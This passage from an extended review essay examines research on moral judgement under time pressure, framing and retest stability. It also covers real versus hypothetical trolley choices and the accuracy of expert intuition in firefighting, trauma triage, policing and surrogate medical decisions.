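In Footbridge and similar cases, people who approve of the sacrifice usually take longer to answer than people who refuse. For years, this looked like independent support for Greene. Tinghög and colleagues describe a different explanation from the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay, who think that both answers come to mind intuitively and compete. Which one wins depends on the person and the dilemma, and people take longer when the two answers are closely matched. Most people refuse to push, so agreeing is unusual, and unusual answers tend to be slow.

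The two explanations make different predictions about dilemmas that divide people evenly. If consequentialist answers need an extra step, they should be slower there too. Baron and his colleagues found no difference in speed on these dilemmas. Baron and Gürçay then combined 26 experiments that had recorded response times and concluded that speed does not reliably predict which answer a person will give.

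The original response times from 2001 were also flawed. Some of Greene's personal dilemmas were easy to answer. For example, nearly everybody said at once that an architect may not push his unpleasant boss off a building. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that a few such cases had made deontological answers look fast.

Białek and De Neys asked whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save five have noticed the difference in the number of lives. In a serial version of the dual-process model, intuition first produces a refusal, and only people who then deliberate take account of the five. In a parallel version, intuition and deliberation start together, so everyone feels some conflict. Białek and De Neys favour a hybrid version, in which intuition produces both the thought that killing is wrong and the thought that five lives are more than one.

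Reversed dilemmas, in which a person could kill five people to save one, can test whether people who refuse to kill one to save five think about the numbers. Nobody has a reason to kill five to save one, so refusing should be easy. If people who refuse in the ordinary version never think about the numbers, they should be equally confident in both versions. In an earlier study, these people were slower and less confident in the ordinary version. In 2017 Białek and De Neys repeated the comparison while participants held a complicated pattern of five dots in memory, which should have hampered deliberate counting of lives. Those who refused were still less confident in the ordinary version, and the difference was just as large.

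Hand movements provide similar evidence. The psychologist Gregory Koop had people move a computer mouse to one of two answers in the upper corners of a screen. Their paths bent towards the answer they did not choose, as much for those who refused the sacrifice as for those who accepted it. These results are hard to reconcile with the serial version, but they are about feeling a conflict, and a person can feel the pull of five lives immediately and still need time to act on it.

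In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people twice whether it was right to sacrifice some people to save more. Participants first had to answer quickly while remembering a pattern, and could then think for as long as they liked before answering again. More than 70% of the final answers in favor of the sacrifice followed a first answer that was also in favor, so people who approved usually did not have to reason their way to it. This counts against Greene's account, which predicts that people who end up approving will often start by refusing.

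Alejandro Rosas and David Aguilar-Pardo put people under more time pressure. In four online studies with 2,264 participants, published in 2020, they told one group to think fast and gave them very little time. They told another group to consider the case carefully and made them wait. All the dilemmas were personal. The paper's title states their conclusion: *Extreme time-pressure reveals utilitarian intuitions in sacrificial dilemmas*. The four studies belong to the group that combined several methods and had a negative average.

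With a very short limit, people may also not take the story in. Readers who skim Footbridge might register five deaths against one but miss that they would have to push the man with their own hands. Their answers would then look like consequentialist intuitions, although they had answered a simpler question. This might also explain why Tinghög and colleagues found people more willing to push, though they did not test this explanation.

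Tinghög and colleagues also suggest that people may apply rules such as "don't do harm" or "save the most lives" automatically because they worked them out or learned them years before. If so, reasoning matters a good deal, but most of it happens long before the experiment, where a time limit cannot affect it. This would explain the small effects in the meta-analyses, and it would mean that a quick answer may still reflect earlier thought.

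### Separating the two inclinations

A sacrificial dilemma allows only two answers, so a person who refuses may object strongly to harming somebody or may not care much about the number of lives saved. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a technique called process dissociation to distinguish these two possibilities. Along with ordinary dilemmas, they used versions in which the harm saves no additional lives, so both concern for outcomes and a rule against harm favour refusing.

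Suppose people reject the harm 90% of the time when it saves no extra lives and 54% of the time when it saves some. The method assumes that people choose based on outcomes with probability U. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D. If they do neither, they accept the harm.

When the harm saves nobody extra, either concern leads to a refusal:

U + (1 − U) × D = 0.90

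When the harm does save more people, only the rule leads to a refusal:

(1 − U) × D = 0.54

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U = 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36. The second line then gives D = 0.54 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.84. These people care moderately about outcomes and object strongly to harm. A person can score high on both measures or low on both.

Now suppose that hurried people reject the harm in 60% of ordinary dilemmas instead of 54%. In an experiment with only ordinary dilemmas, this would count as support for Greene. But if hurried people still reject the harm in 90% of the dilemmas where it saves nobody extra, U falls from 0.36 to 0.30 and D barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.86. Their concern for outcomes has weakened, as Greene's model implies. If they instead reject it in 96% of those dilemmas, U stays at 0.36 and D rises to 0.94. In that case they care about outcomes as much as before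 but object more strongly to harm.

Conway and Gawronski found the first pattern in an experiment with 56 students, some of whom had to memorise a string of characters. Later results have been less clear. The 2024 meta-analysis combined 12 process-dissociation studies with 2,577 people and found that encouraging deliberation raised U by 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23. That is nearly twice the effect for ordinary dilemmas, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no effect.

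Comparisons between people are also mixed. Across eight studies, Patil et al. (2021) found that people who reasoned better, or were more inclined to reflect, had a stronger preference for consequentialist solutions and no weaker concern about harm. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found practically no link with intelligence in three studies of 675 people (the correlation was −0.02). Even a strong link would not settle what time pressure does, because people who like to reason may have formed different moral views over many years, which an extra minute to think would not reproduce in others.

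Process dissociation also cannot distinguish a strong rule against harm from a simple dislike of intervening, because refusing the harm always means doing nothing. Gawronski and others later developed the CNI model, which separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes research that distinguished the same three things. When people thought about the reasons for their choices, they became more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the dual-process model.

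### Whether slower is better

If Greene is right that longer thought makes people somewhat more consequentialist, their answers could become better or worse. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he argued that on unfamiliar problems they are likely to become better. He compared the mind to a camera, with emotional reactions as its automatic settings and deliberate reasoning as its manual mode. Emotional reactions are quick, and they work well on problems where evolution, culture or personal experience has shaped them by trial and error. On an unfamiliar problem nothing has shaped them, so it would take something like a miracle for them to give the right answer. Greene concluded that people facing such problems should rely less on intuition and more on deliberate reasoning, which he believes tends to favour consequentialist answers.

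Whether Footbridge is an unfamiliar problem depends on how it is described. Few people have faced a runaway boxcar, but humans have long experience of violence and of what happens to groups whose members may kill one another when it seems useful. Deliberate reasoning can also rest on intuition. Someone who reasons that five deaths are worse than one assumes that losses to different people add up, which Taurek denied, and this assumption is as much an intuition as the one against pushing.

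The philosopher Selim Berker had made a more general objection in 2009, in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, which replied to Greene's earlier work. He thought the best version of Greene's argument was roughly that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is up close and personal, that this is morally irrelevant, and that we should therefore discount those intuitions. Berker argued that the conclusion depends on the second step, which brain scans and response times don't support. That step comes from a moral intuition that anyone could consult without doing an experiment. A philosopher who thinks that laying hands on a man makes a moral difference could accept all of Greene's data and conclude that deontological intuitions respond to something important.

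Greene answered that experiments can reveal what influences our moral judgements, which we often do not know. In one set of experiments, he and his colleagues found that about twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor with a remote switch as approved of pushing him by hand, although in both cases the man's death is the means of saving the five. Hardly anybody, on reflection, thinks that killing is worse because it requires muscular force. Someone who approves of using the trapdoor but not of pushing therefore has reason to reconsider at least one of those judgements.

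Berker is right that this still needs a moral premise, but most people accept that premise, and without the experiment they would not have known that it applied to them. Greene's argument works in this narrow form, against the part of the objection to pushing that depends on physical contact. It does not answer the objection to using a man's body as a means, which many people still have when a trapdoor replaces the push. It also does not support a general preference for slow judgements over fast ones. If Bago and De Neys are right that consequentialist answers are often intuitive too, anyone who distrusts intuition has as much reason to doubt those answers as the others.

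The case for taking more time is much stronger when there is a fact to get right. The small jellybean bowl offers the better chance, and time pressure nearly doubled the share of people who chose the other one. In the rescue with a 0.3 chance of success, a hurried rescuer may be more likely to misjudge that chance than to change his mind about whether five lives outweigh one. This is a guess based on one laboratory task, and a rescue is a very different setting. The people in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers reading short stories on a screen, and they might choose differently in a virtual-reality car or when real electric shocks are at stake. Most of them also had no training for the emergencies they read about. On Greene's own account, a paramedic's quick judgement about a kind of accident she has attended many times deserves more trust than a student's quick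 judgement about a boxcar.

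## Whether people's moral choices are stable

Most people give the same answer when asked the same moral question twice, but on questions that divide opinion, about one answer in seven changes within a week or two. Experiments that compare averages, like those on time pressure, can easily miss these changes. If ten people in a hundred switch from yes to no and another ten from no to yes, the average stays the same.

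Consistency, or giving the same answer to the same problem, is necessary for high reliability but not sufficient.

### Wording and order

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording or order when the facts stay the same. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. A and C have the same outcome, but 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose C.

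*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described the same options once by their good outcomes and once by their bad ones. When different groups read the two wordings, their judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. But small studies with weak effects were suspiciously rare, and many results fell right at the usual threshold for significance. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates for 93 missing studies, the average effect fell to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

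If opinion is evenly divided overall, an effect of 0.50 means about 61% approve under one wording and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%. Tversky and Kahneman's gap of 50 percentage points was therefore far larger than typical.

The average also depends heavily on the disease problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared, 116 came from the original version and 91 from variations, such as a different catastrophe or number of lives. The effect was about the same whether or not lives were at stake, but there is much less evidence about other kinds of moral choice than the total of 146 experiments suggests.

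There is also some doubt about whether people's answers to the disease problem are mistaken. Each program saves 200 people on average, so someone who judges by expected lives has no reason to prefer either, and letting the wording decide does no harm. But people who think certainty matters make an error if the wording changes their choice, because A and C are equally certain. Some critics add that the two wordings give different information, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection has to be argued case by case, and that making different choices under truly equivalent wordings would still show unreliability.

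Framing also affects people's answers to trolley cases. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that more people agreed to act when the options mentioned saving people than when they mentioned killing them. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, reviewed 53 articles and listed 36 features of a situation that significantly change people's answers without changing which option is the consequentialist one. Not all of these effects show that people are unreliable. One of the features is whether the agent throws a switch or pushes a man, and many philosophers think that matters morally. It is much harder to defend an answer that depends on the reader's mood or on whether the dilemma is in a foreign language.

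The influence of question order is equally hard to defend. People who judge Footbridge first are less likely to approve of diverting the trolley in Switch afterwards. Perhaps people who have just refused to push a man want to be consistent, so they refuse to divert the trolley too. Whatever the cause, some people would have answered differently about Switch if they had judged it first.

Training in philosophy does not seem to make moral choices more stable. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave trolley cases and the disease problem to professional philosophers and to academics from other fields. Order and wording affected the philosophers at least as much as the others. The effects were no smaller when participants had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, or among those who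 claimed expertise on those issues. This is a problem for moral philosophy, which often tests theories against philosophers' intuitions.

### The same question a week later

In a retest, the same people answer the same question on different days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in each of which one death would save five people, and to judge them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so that fewer participants would recognise the stories.

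Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint from one session to the next. The figure was 8% for a transplant case, 10% for Footbridge and 20% for a case involving gas. Those who crossed the midpoint moved 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small shift around the middle of the scale. Still, first answers predicted second ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66, the same as in an earlier retest by Erik Helzer and colleagues.

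A choice between two patients is closer to the decisions doctors have to make. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled.

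The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In the second study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient in 53% of their answers.

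Those percentages count only the less common answers, so they understate how inconsistent people were. Based on the published averages and spread, two answers picked at random from the same person on that pair would conflict about a fifth of the time.

Accidental clicks explain little of this, because participants could go back before confirming a choice and did so in fewer than 2% of trials. Changing one's mind for good reasons is no cause for concern, but few people revise their values within a single session. Researchers can therefore check for changes that are unlikely to reflect revised values by showing the same pair twice in one sitting, as Boerstler and colleagues did in their second study. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used the same method with a larger group, of whom 404 completed at least three sessions.

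People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult and took longer to decide, which suggests that the choices were close, not that their moral views had changed. If two patients' claims are almost equal, giving the kidney to either is at worst a small mistake, but which patient gets it then depends partly on the day the decision-maker is asked.

### What a change of answer proves

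Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two groups and describe the same act to each group in different words. In one group 70% approve of the act, and in the other 45% do. Because the assignment was random, only the wording should make the groups differ. The act is either right or wrong, however it is described. Either way, the share of people who are wrong differs by 25 percentage points between the groups, so at least 25% of one group must be wrong. If the groups are equal in size, the average error rate is at least half that gap, or 12.5%.

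The actual levels of approval raise this minimum to 42.5% of answers. If approval is right, 30% of the first group and 55% of the second are wrong, an average of 42.5%. If disapproval is right, 70% and 45% are wrong, an average of 57.5%.

The smaller figure, 12.5%, is still useful because it requires fewer assumptions than the 42.5%, which depends on there being one right answer for everybody. Suppose instead that the right answer varies with people's values, and that a share p of people ought to approve. The share of people who are wrong is then at least |0.70 − p| in the first group and |0.45 − p| in the second. These add up to at least 0.25, so the average error is again at least 12.5%. Even a relativist has to accept this minimum, unless the two options are tied or the wording gives somebody a real reason to change their answer.

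The same calculation gives a minimum error of about 11% for the average framing effect McDonald and colleagues found before correction, and about 5% for the corrected effect.

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that about 80% of the moral intuitions in framing experiments do not change with the wording, and that moral intuitions are therefore fairly reliable.

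Her figure comes from the gap between groups, and McDonald and colleagues object that one cannot tell from such a gap how many individuals would change their answers, because it is only the net change. In the example, the gap would be 25 points if 25% of people would approve only under the first wording and nobody would approve only under the second. It would also be 25 points if 55% would approve only under the first wording and 30% only under the second, and then 85% of people would give an answer that depended on the wording.

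Even on the most favourable reading, a stable answer may be wrong. Suppose that 75% of people in the example are unaffected by the wording, with 45% approving under both versions and 30% under neither. If the question has one right answer, either the 45% or the 30% are wrong under both versions. That accounts for at least 30 of the 42.5 points. The other 12.5 come from the 25% whose answers depend on the wording, since each of them is wrong under one version.

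Demaree-Cotton could fairly reply that this is an argument from disagreement, whereas she was answering one from framing. On that narrower question, she and her critics disagree less than they seem to. Her 80% implies a gap of about 20 points, while the average effect that McDonald and colleagues report implies about 22 before correction and only 10 afterward. They argue that how much error is acceptable depends on what is at stake. An error rate of 5% might not matter in a seminar, but it would matter in a hospital that allocated kidneys this way.

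### Mice and meals

Someone who gives the same answer on paper every week may still act differently when the choice is real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students one at a time into a laboratory at Ghent University with two cages wired to an electric-shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked, as the students learned afterwards.

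Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of another 83 who only read a description of the same situation, 66% said they would press it.

All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas, and those who faced real mice had done so one to two weeks earlier. The answers to these dilemmas predicted what the students who only read about the mice said they would do, but did not significantly predict what the students facing real mice did. Students who had favoured consequentialist options on paper did, however, report less doubt and discomfort about their choice in the laboratory.

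Four groups of critics replied. Evans and Brandt pointed out that finding a significant link in one group and none in the other does not prove that the links differ, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. The original figures support them. The odds ratio was 2.14 for the readers and 1.35 for the students with real mice, but the published test statistic for the second figure implies a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes 2.14, so the link could have been just as strong with real mice. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their study had not settled the matter, though they still thought that written dilemmas had little predictive value.

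It is also unclear whether people overestimate or underestimate their willingness to intervene. The students with the mice underestimated it, but participants overestimated it in an earlier experiment by Colman, Gold and Pulford, which they describe in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but one other child would lose a meal instead. Among British participants, 91% said they would click and 80% of those with a real choice did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

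Bostyn and Roets reply that the harm in the meals experiment was only the loss of a benefit the researchers had provided, and that it affected children on another continent weeks later. Shocking an animal in the same room is a different kind of act. But a train dispatcher also decides about people he cannot see, so it is not obvious which experiment is closer to a real emergency.

Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students believed in the shocks. On average, the students said afterwards that they had been 55% sure there would be none, although most had felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. In *What we say and what we do*, an earlier study of real and imagined choices, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) did more to make the shocks believable. Participants could keep money by letting another person receive shocks. The participants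 met that person beforehand and saw the room where the shocks would take place, and the researchers excluded anyone who expressed disbelief. People were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was imaginary.

Plunkett and Greene objected that researchers use trolley dilemmas to study how moral thinking works, not to predict what a particular person will do. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) added that hypothetical cases show which rules people believe in and how they judge others, whether or not they follow those rules themselves. This is a good defence of surveys about acceptance, because most people will judge a doctor's or a machine's decision without ever making one like it. It is a much weaker defence of surveys about how people would choose in an emergency.

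### Real shocks, twice

Bostyn and his colleagues later ran a larger experiment with human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a preprint, reports two studies with 794 participants in which the shocks were minor but real. Each participant met three people who were working with the experimenters. If the participant did nothing, two of them would receive a painful shock. To spare those two, the participant had to walk up to the third, look that person in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

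Participants had answered written dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers helped predict what they did. The researchers describe the prediction as moderate, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Neither the victims' sex nor how close the participant stood to them had a significant effect.

Experiments with money also suggest that moral choices are stable. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. His 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier, and those answers significantly predicted whose bonuses they destroyed. He recruited about 80% of them from the two ends of a personality scale, which could make the link look stronger than it would be in the general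 population, and a dollar is a small stake. But any link after so long would be surprising if hypothetical answers were just noise.

Participants in the shock experiment watched how their choice affected the three people, and then had to choose again. About a third switched. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. Chance alone could lead two-thirds of people to repeat their choice. If 79% of people redirected the shock each time and the two choices were unrelated, about 67% (0.79 × 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.21) would make the same choice twice.

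Most of those who switched did so to spread the harm evenly, so not all of this switching should be counted as inconsistency. By the second round they knew who had already suffered, and following the same principle meant choosing differently. One participant explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

Spreading the shocks more fairly increases their number. Someone who redirects the shock both times causes two shocks, both to the same person. Someone who redirects it once and does nothing once causes three, one to each person. A consequentialist could still prefer the second policy if a second shock to the same person were more than twice as bad as a first shock to somebody new. Otherwise, the person who switches between choices gives up some overall welfare for fairness, as Taurek did with his coin.

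A participant who switches without such a reason, because pressing the button just feels worse the second time, may be inconsistent. The researchers could not distinguish these cases by looking at choices alone, so they had to ask people for their motives, and people may invent a principle afterwards to explain what they did. A better test would be to ask participants before the first round what they would do in the second round after each possible outcome of the first. If they then followed their plan, the switch would be part of a consistent policy.

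The kidney studies come closer to testing for inconsistency alone, because the patients' details were the same and nobody had received a kidney between sessions. The minimum error rates above apply only when the facts stay the same, so they do not apply to the second round of shocks.

In real emergencies, past events are often relevant. A dispatcher might have to decide whether to spare a neighbourhood that has already had one derailment, a moral question that a survey about a single boxcar does not cover.

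### Dilemmas at the wheel

Researchers cannot make people choose whom to run over in real life, but they can simulate the choice in virtual reality. In 2016, Kathryn Francis and colleagues found that people tend to make more consequentialist choices in virtual trolley cases than in written ones. Bostyn and his co-authors saw a parallel with their experiment on mice, but pointed out that nobody had shown that virtual choices are closer to real ones. A participant in a headset sees the victims and has to move, but knows that nobody will die.

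Leon Sütfeld and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, had people steer a virtual car that was about to hit one of two obstacles and choose which to spare. The obstacles were randomly selected objects, animals and human beings. When drivers had about four seconds to choose, a simple model described their choices well. It gave each kind of obstacle a single value and predicted that the driver would spare the more valuable one. When drivers had only about one second, their choices were less consistent.

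The written dilemmas showed only a small average effect of time pressure, and the two findings are compatible. Suppose that haste makes one driver in ten steer into the wrong lane by accident. If a dilemma divides drivers evenly, the slips cancel out and the average stays the same. If 90% of drivers mean to spare a child, only 82% will do so, and drivers will seem to care less about the child even though their values have not changed. Slips like these could explain why hurried people were more willing to push in Tinghög and colleagues' Footbridge dilemma, where most people refuse, but not why approval also rose in Switch, where most people already approved.

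Sütfeld and colleagues took the loss of consistency as an argument for letting algorithms make such decisions. It is a good argument when the inconsistency comes from slips, because a programmer has months to make a decision that a driver must make in a second. But a car can rank lives consistently and still rank them wrongly. Some machines are also inconsistent, including language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a question.

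## How well trained people decide in emergencies

People who handle emergencies for a living can draw on experience that most people who answer trolley questions lack. They seldom compare options before acting. Their accuracy depends heavily on the task. Some nurses can tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests detect it, but trauma doctors examining patients at the scene miss nearly half of life-threatening abdominal injuries.

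### Recognising the situation

In 1985 the American psychologist Gary Klein began studying how fire commanders choose what to do while a building burns. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The interviews covered 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. The commanders made 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

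At 127 of the 156 decision points, commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do about it. They compared options at only 18, although Klein had expected them to compare two options, instead of many, when hurried. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, the firefighters told the researchers that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures. But Klein and colleagues found no procedure that a complete novice could have followed safely. For example, a novice could learn to leave a building when the roof is about to collapse, but would lack the experience to tell when that is.

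Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. A commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises the type of fire. This tells him what to expect and brings to mind an action that usually works. He then imagines carrying out that action in this particular building. If he foresees no problem, he goes ahead. Otherwise he adjusts the action, or moves on to the next most plausible one if he cannot easily fix it. He takes the first action that seems to work rather than searching for the best.

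At a chemical plant, for example, one commander had to put out a fire close to storage tanks that might explode. Foam smothers a chemical fire and water cools the tanks, but the water dilutes the foam if both are used together. He cooled the tanks first, and once he judged from the steam and heat waves that they were no longer likely to explode, he turned off the water and applied foam.

Recognition also helps a commander notice when something is wrong. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the failure of the water did not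 fit an ordinary house fire.

These interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide, but poor evidence of how well they decide, because the researchers were studying the decision process and not whether the decisions were correct. They also relied on the officers' memories of incidents that had stood out. The researchers did find some errors of judgement. At an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week, the local commanders faced a fire outside their experience. They relied on recognition at 10 of 22 decision points and eventually brought in consultants. In the other incidents, commanders relied on recognition at 117 of 134 decision points.

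The model mostly describes how people choose a way to reach a goal they have already set. Years of fighting fires can teach a commander how long a floor will hold, but it is less clear that they teach him how much risk to three firefighters is acceptable to save one resident.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who devised the disease problem with Tversky, had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent his studying its successes. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment has regular cues and they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

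The nurses who recognised infected babies met both conditions. They worked in neonatal intensive care, where they saw many sick infants and soon found out which ones had infections. At first they could not explain how they recognised the infections. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

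Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein cite an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease to the patients he suspected. Because his predictions kept coming true, he had good reason to feel confident in them.

House fires usually meet both conditions, because fire behaves fairly regularly and a commander can see within minutes whether the water is working. A fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may not. Paramedics' work meets them only partly. Paramedics see many patients and can tell quickly whether clearing an airway has helped, but internal bleeding may show few early signs, and a crew that leaves a patient at a hospital may never learn what the scan showed.

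Police officers get plenty of practice at calming people down, but many never fire at anyone, so they have little chance to learn from real shootings. Missile-warning officers have even less, because none has seen the start of a nuclear attack, and exercises use whatever cues their designers imagine an attack would produce. They can become skilled at recognising equipment faults, but there are no past attacks from which to judge how well they would recognise a real one.

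The same person can therefore be an expert at one part of a job and little better than a novice at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They also warn that a person's confidence in an intuition is not a reliable sign that it comes from skill.

### Finding the seriously injured

Ambulance crews have to decide which injured patients need a specialist trauma hospital. Their accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of seriously injured patients they identify, and specificity is the share of other patients they correctly judge not to need specialist care. *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2024) measured both in four regions of England, counting a patient as identified if the crew took them to a major trauma centre and called ahead to warn it.

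The crews identified 46.7% of the seriously injured patients (sensitivity) and raised false alarms for 5.5% of the rest (a specificity of 94.5%). Sensitivity fell from 80.6% for children under 16 to 22.7% for people over 90. It was 26% in the south-west and 67% in London, where the crews also raised more false alarms.

These results do not necessarily mean the crews judged badly. Earlier economic studies had recommended accepting low sensitivity in exchange for high specificity, because trauma centres have limited room. Fewer than 1% of the patients the crews did not identify later had an urgent trauma intervention. How many unnecessary trips are justified to avoid missing one patient is partly a moral question, and other bodies have answered it differently. According to *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, an American surgeons' committee allows trauma systems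 to send at most 5% of severely injured patients to a lower-level hospital, and the Dutch limit is 10%. No inclusive trauma system has met either standard.

The English crews also had checklists, so these figures do not measure unaided judgement. But the crews often departed from the checklists, and Fuller and colleagues calculated what would have happened if they had followed them. The mandatory items on the West Midlands list would have identified 46% of seriously injured patients, almost the same share as the crews did, but would have raised false alarms for 12% of the others, compared with about 5% for the crews. This suggests that the crews' judgement added something, though *The role of emergency medical service providers in the decision-making process* describes the wider research on that question as undecided.

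*Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* (Wohlgemut, Marsden and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring unaided judgement. It compared the diagnoses that experienced trauma doctors in London made at the scene, without ultrasound, with the hospital's later findings in 947 patients. The doctors detected 69.7% of life-threatening injuries to the head, 58.7% of those to the chest and 51.9% of those to the abdomen. They identified only 8 of 34 unstable pelvic fractures. When they diagnosed a life-threatening abdominal injury, they were right 31% of the time.

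The doctors had some sense of when they were guessing. When they had recorded doubt, with a word such as "possibly" or a question mark, the odds that they had diagnosed an injury that was not there were about six times as high. This is consistent with Kahneman and Klein, who say only that confidence is an unreliable guide, but it suggests that a trained person's doubts are worth recording.

Clinicians seem to identify injuries more reliably in better conditions. *Identification of major hemorrhage in trauma patients in the prehospital setting* cites a meta-analysis in which clinical examination found 46% of life-threatening injuries before patients reached hospital and 76% afterwards. Wohlgemut and colleagues point out that a doctor in a hospital may already have seen a scan, which could explain some of the difference.

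More training may help too. In *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, the hospital failed to call its trauma team for 2% of the severely injured patients who arrived with anaesthetist-staffed units and 17% of those who arrived with paramedics. But the two types of crew may have carried different kinds of patients, and the study left out any patients a crew had wrongly taken elsewhere.

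Statistical or mechanical rules often judge at least as accurately as professionals. Kahneman and Klein describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the two. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Rules do best when the cues are weak, because they use them more consistently than people do. However, most of these tasks were not emergencies, and a rule needs a large set of similar past cases.

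### Guns and phones

In experiments published in 2002, the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues showed people pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. Participants had less than a second to press one button to shoot or another to hold fire. They shot armed men faster if the men were Black. With a tighter time limit, they also shot unarmed Black men by mistake more often than unarmed white men.

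In a 2007 study, Correll's team gave the task to police officers and members of the public. The officers were faster and better at telling guns from other objects. The public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white man, while the officers applied about the same standard to both. Race still affected how quickly both groups responded. Training and experience seem to reduce errors without removing the association behind them, although people who join the police may already differ from the public.

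More realistic simulations have produced different results. Lois James and her colleagues had 80 officers respond to life-sized video scenes with a modified handgun, and reported in 2016 that the officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The officers may have been especially careful because they knew researchers were watching, or because they feared the consequences of shooting a Black suspect. Simulations also cannot establish how often officers make mistakes on the street. For example, half the men in Correll's game had guns, a far larger share than an officer would meet on patrol.

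### What the patient would have wanted

When a patient can no longer speak, a surrogate, usually a close relative, is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. To test surrogates, researchers ask patients who can still answer what treatment they would want in various imagined illnesses, and ask their relatives to predict the answers.

David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in 2006 and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. An experiment by Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) with 401 older patients and their surrogates also found that writing a living will, and even discussing it together, did not improve the surrogates' predictions.

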